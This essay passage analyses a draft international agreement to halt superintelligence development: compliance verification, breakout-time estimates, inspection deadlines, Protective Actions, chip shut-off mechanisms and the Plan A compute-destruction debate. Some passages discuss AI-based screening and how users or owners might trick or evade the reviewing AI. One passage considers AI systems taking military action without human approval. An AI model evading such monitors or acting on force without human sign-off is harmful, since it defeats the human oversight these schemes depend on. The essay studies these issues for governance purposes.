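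Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Scher's own rough guess is that algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped. Three years would then bring one year's worth of progress, making a run of 10^24 FLOP three or six times as effective instead of 27 or 216 times. Governments could plausibly keep track of 500 people, but how much stopping their work would slow progress depends on whether the guess is right.

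In his 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits or support those checks. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he favours automated review, in which an AI reads their code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors would need proof that the review covered all the code and that nobody could trick the reviewing AI.

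The law itself would discourage most people. Scher expects effort on frontier research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, although he calls the figure speculative. He warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Harack and colleagues have less faith in methods that depend on people. They think governments could set these up quickly, but that they are too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves. This unreliability is manageable for declared chips, because technical methods can do most of the checking. It is a more serious problem for research on small hidden clusters, where inspectors have to rely mostly on interviews, informants and spies.

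### When AI does the research

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft on the assumption that AI could not yet do much AI research. As of August 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to bring ASI much closer through inference, so inspectors could concentrate on telling training from inference. That assumption is now out of date, because by December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Scher wrote in June that humans remained important, but that AI would probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

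This makes monitoring inference much harder. If an AI is designing a better training method, a classifier that looks for training will detect only ordinary inference. Repeating the work exactly will confirm that the owner reported it truthfully, but not that it was legal. Inspectors would need software that examines what users ask and what the AI replies. Many AI companies already screen conversations for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the screening covers every conversation, and users might disguise their requests.

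Authorities could instead allow chips to run only approved models. They would then have to show that each approved model cannot do restricted research, but no current test can reliably determine the upper limit of what a model can do.

Automation also makes it less useful to track researchers. Human experts are rare, but anyone with a capable model's parameters can copy it. Once AI can do the research unaided, a secret project needs only chips and a suitable model, and employs fewer people who might report it. Scher sees one advantage, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But he considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because their chips could run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them.

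Besides the spread of hardware, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also points to continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A freely available model that could do AI research would be especially damaging, because any hidden cluster could use it. Barnett thinks governments may be unable to tell when they are about to pass the point of no return, so he recommends inexpensive precautions now. According to MIRI, these include developing verification technology and sharing information between the United States and China. The three technical papers help with verification, but none of them provides a trusted way to screen what AI is working on, which a halt agreed today would also need.

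## How long breakout would take and how the draft tries to lengthen it

A government that broke the halt would start with existing AI models, people who know how to improve them, and all the chips it could hide or seize. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in existence might make breakout too fast for other countries to stop. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. However, the draft leaves both in place and doesn't estimate how long breakout would take in that case.

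Scher and colleagues come closest to giving a figure for breakout time when they say that, once AI can do AI research by itself, it might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They also say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's frontier AI to ASI.

### What can be calculated

In principle, breakout time is:

time to prepare + (FLOP for experiments + FLOP for training) ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second for each chip)

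Only the speed of a chip is well known. Scher's guess at the number of hidden chips spans a factor of 50, and nobody knows how much computation ASI needs. If an estimate of that computation is ten times too low, the estimated computing time will be ten times too short. Better algorithms would also shorten the work during the project. According to a December 2025 post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog, developers catching up with the frontier might gain as much as sixtyfold in efficiency each year, compared with threefold in the draft.

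The table shows how long a single training run of a given size would take, calculated from the draft's assumptions about chip speed. The last column is for a tenth of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, which is roughly China's share.

| Size of run | 10,000 hidden chips | A seized centre with 100,000 chips | 1.6 million seized chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 117 days | 11.7 days | 18 hours |
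| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 117 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 32 years | 3.2 years | 73 days |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the legal limit, would be enough for some of the leading models of 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train. Other developers have used more, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs took about 5×10^26 FLOP around the time MIRI published the draft.

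These figures are not breakout times, because none of those models is ASI. They also leave out experiments and failed runs, which could use more computation than the final training. The last column assumes that a government could make chips at many sites work on one job, which would be difficult. But a defector might not need to repeat the training of a 2026 model, because the agreement leaves existing models in use. A government that seized a company's data centre could take its best model and start improving it immediately.

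### How quickly the agreement could respond

Under Article XI, a government that suspects a violation notifies the accused government. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining government can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the Council approves the inspection, the accused must open the site within 24 hours.

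Inspectors following this procedure might wait six days to get inside, even if the Council decided instantly. A government could save up to five of those days by asking the Council for an inspection straight away instead of first seeking an explanation, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues chose five because digital developments can spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long.

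These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards but long compared with the training times. A country using 1.6 million chips could finish a 10^26 run before it had to acknowledge a complaint. At a seized centre with 100,000 chips, six days would be half the run. A secret project with 10,000 chips would leave more time, but the run would already be over if intelligence services took four months to find it.

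The complaints procedure matters less at declared sites, because inspectors would be there continuously and their governments would know within hours if the host country expelled them. The difficulty there would be stopping the training in time. Challenge inspections matter more for suspected secret sites, where the rules give the accused country several advantages. Foreign officials may watch the site during the 24-hour wait and search people and vehicles leaving it, but people inside could still delete data. Members of the inspection team need the accused country's approval. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

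The most serious weakness is the consensus rule, which would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under Article IX of that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. Adopting that default would remove the formal veto, although a powerful country could still refuse to admit inspectors.

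### Acting without the Council

The draft deals with blocked inspections by letting governments investigate and act by themselves. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which each combine it with their own intelligence. If either finds credible evidence that someone is working towards ASI in violation of the agreement, Article XII allows it to take "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks to sabotage the work, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members have the same right, and any of them may also act against countries outside the agreement.

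A government may act without the Council's permission, but except in emergencies it must first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement of its targets and the conditions for stopping, act only as far as necessary, and stop once the threat is over. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions, and the Council reviews it afterwards. MIRI describes the military operations as narrow and targeted, for use only if other methods fail.

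Scher and colleagues spell all this out because they think that deterrence is central to the agreement and that clear threats deter better than vague ones. They point to several precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998, a bombing campaign followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors.

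All of these targets were in countries without nuclear weapons. The attacks show that governments sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but they are weak evidence that China would bomb a data centre in Virginia, or that the United States would bomb one in Inner Mongolia. In either case, a promise not to retaliate would be hard to believe. A cyberattack would be less dangerous, but the defender could prepare for it. Article XII is therefore most credible against smaller countries, but the United States and China have the most chips and the best chance of a fast breakout.

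### Slowing a defector down

If governments may hesitate to use force, it helps to make a breakout slower or easier to stop without it. Consolidating chips in known places mainly makes a breakout easier to stop without force. The draft suggests inspection teams should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. It does not require sites to be far from cities, because Scher and colleagues expect other countries could shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby.

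However, consolidation leaves the host government with large clusters that it could seize. Limits on the connections between chips would reduce this danger. If inspectors had already divided a centre into small groups of chips with slow links between them, the government would have to rewire it before starting a large run.

Caps on chip production would keep breakout from getting faster over time. Article VI allows the Executive Council to limit the number of AI chips that factories make each year, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. Without a cap, if the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of computing power have, it would be about 16 times larger after three years. A country that held the same share of the stock could then finish the same training run about 16 times faster. But the cap is optional, and the United States and China would both have to agree to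 it.

Under Article XV, a government that leaves openly must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions if it worked towards ASI. The notice period is much longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the surrender of equipment goes beyond anything Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier treaties.

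These rules would help with a government that wanted to leave but had no plans to build ASI, but one that wanted ASI would have little reason to announce its departure and give up the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

They therefore list three stronger measures that negotiators could add:

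- The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that they stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.
- Countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

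Licences have an advantage over shut-off switches, because a worried government would only have to stop renewing them. If each licence lasted a week, seized chips would stop within a week even if the other governments were still arguing about the evidence. Switches and licences would both have to withstand tampering by the country that holds the chips. Scher and colleagues say that the missing options would take only "a little technological investment", but elsewhere they estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. None of the three measures would affect hidden chips.

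### The case for destroying the chips

Destroying the chips would avoid many of these difficulties. There would be no large centres to seize, and inspectors would not have to work out what millions of chips were doing. A defector would first need to build chip factories, which is slow and hard to hide. Other governments would then have years to argue, impose sanctions and prepare, so the agreement would no longer depend on a decision within days.

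Scher and colleagues considered this and decided that the longer breakout time did not clearly justify the drawbacks. People would lose AI services that are safe to use, and countries would lose a reason to join, since the draft lets members keep supervised chips. A harsher agreement would also be harder to negotiate. They think governments can track chips and verify their use well enough, provided leaders are willing to enforce the rules.

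Buying out the hardware would cost around $500 billion, based on the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100 and the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of that year. This estimate is rough because newer chips provide more computing power for the money, and it leaves out the damage to companies that depend on AI.

The choice looked easier when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft than it did by late 2026. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so every chip left for ordinary use could also contribute to a breakout. But better algorithms would also weaken the case for destroying chips, because the estimate of a decade or more assumes that a defector would still need large numbers of specialised chips.

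Governments could also lengthen breakout time by destroying models. The September 2026 LessWrong essay that proposed designing a pause around breakout time treats limits on models and limits on chips as partly interchangeable. In its example, a pause that allowed OpenAI's GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that allowed twice as many chips but no model stronger than Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.0. The essay leans towards destroying the parameters of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's strongest models. It also proposes stricter limits whenever someone leaks a better algorithm or releases a powerful model.

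Destroying models would be cheaper than destroying chips, but the benefit would be limited. Anyone can keep copies of freely available models, which the essay estimates were only six to eight months behind the leading private ones. It would also be hard to prove that a government had not kept a secret copy of a destroyed model, since a model fits on a few storage drives.

### Letting computing power grow

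The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, recommends nearly the opposite approach in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which is written as a story. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They restrict software improvements but keep building data centres, so AI continues to improve mainly through increases in computing power.

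There are good reasons to prefer hardware to software as the source of progress. Software improvements can leak to secret projects, while governments can guard a data centre. More computing power also lets developers use less efficient but safer designs, such as large models that reason in text people can read. The plan depends on finding nearly all the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario's authors think authorities could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Missing 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would leave about 300,000 hidden, which is within the range Scher guessed.

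Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop either country from using its growing stock of chips for a breakout. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If either side cheats, the other stops sending messages and destroys the cheater's data centres.

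Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) argues that this arrangement could make a breakout far more dangerous. The extra chips are like dry wood stacked around a fire that people are trying to contain. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. The speed-up is therefore:

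5^(log10 of the growth in computing power)

A hundredfold increase makes the process 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year at the start of the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also use algorithms that researchers had published before the agreement banned them.

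Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would work at such speeds. Detection might take days, and a defector could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. It could also send troops to defend the sites or secretly disable the shut-off mechanisms. If Europe also had a large stock, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy European data centres within China's reach.

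Even a government that could destroy its rival's data centres might decide not to, because it would expect to lose its own in return. This fear of retaliation, which underlies nuclear deterrence, would protect the cheater under Plan A. China would have another reason to hesitate, because by 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only about a tenth as much if both sides carried out the threat. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

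Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would remove the delay, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy. Governments would also be handing AI control over military force to avoid losing control of AI. Forethought's main alternative is to ban growth in computing power and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if software proved too risky, but would find it very hard to give up chips their economies had come to depend on.

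Plan A includes mutual destruction because its designers knew about the problem. Forethought accepts that progress through hardware is probably safer in other respects and remains sympathetic to the plan. The AI Futures Project presents a stricter shutdown, Plan S, as a serious option that might be better.

The objection also applies to the draft agreement, though less strongly, because the draft restricts AI research and allows a cap on chip production. Without the cap, three years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would make a breakout almost seven times faster by the same rule, shortening a one-year breakout to less than two months. This is a strong case for making the cap mandatory.

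The rule also suggests a compromise between keeping and destroying all the chips. If governments destroyed 90% of the declared chips, a breakout using the rest would take about five times as long, so six months would become two and a half years. However, the AI Futures Project made its estimate for growth in computing power, and the relationship may not hold when computing power shrinks. Destroying declared chips also wouldn't slow a project that used only hidden ones. A secret project with 500,000 hidden chips, the top of Scher's range, could still finish a 10^26 run in a little over two days.
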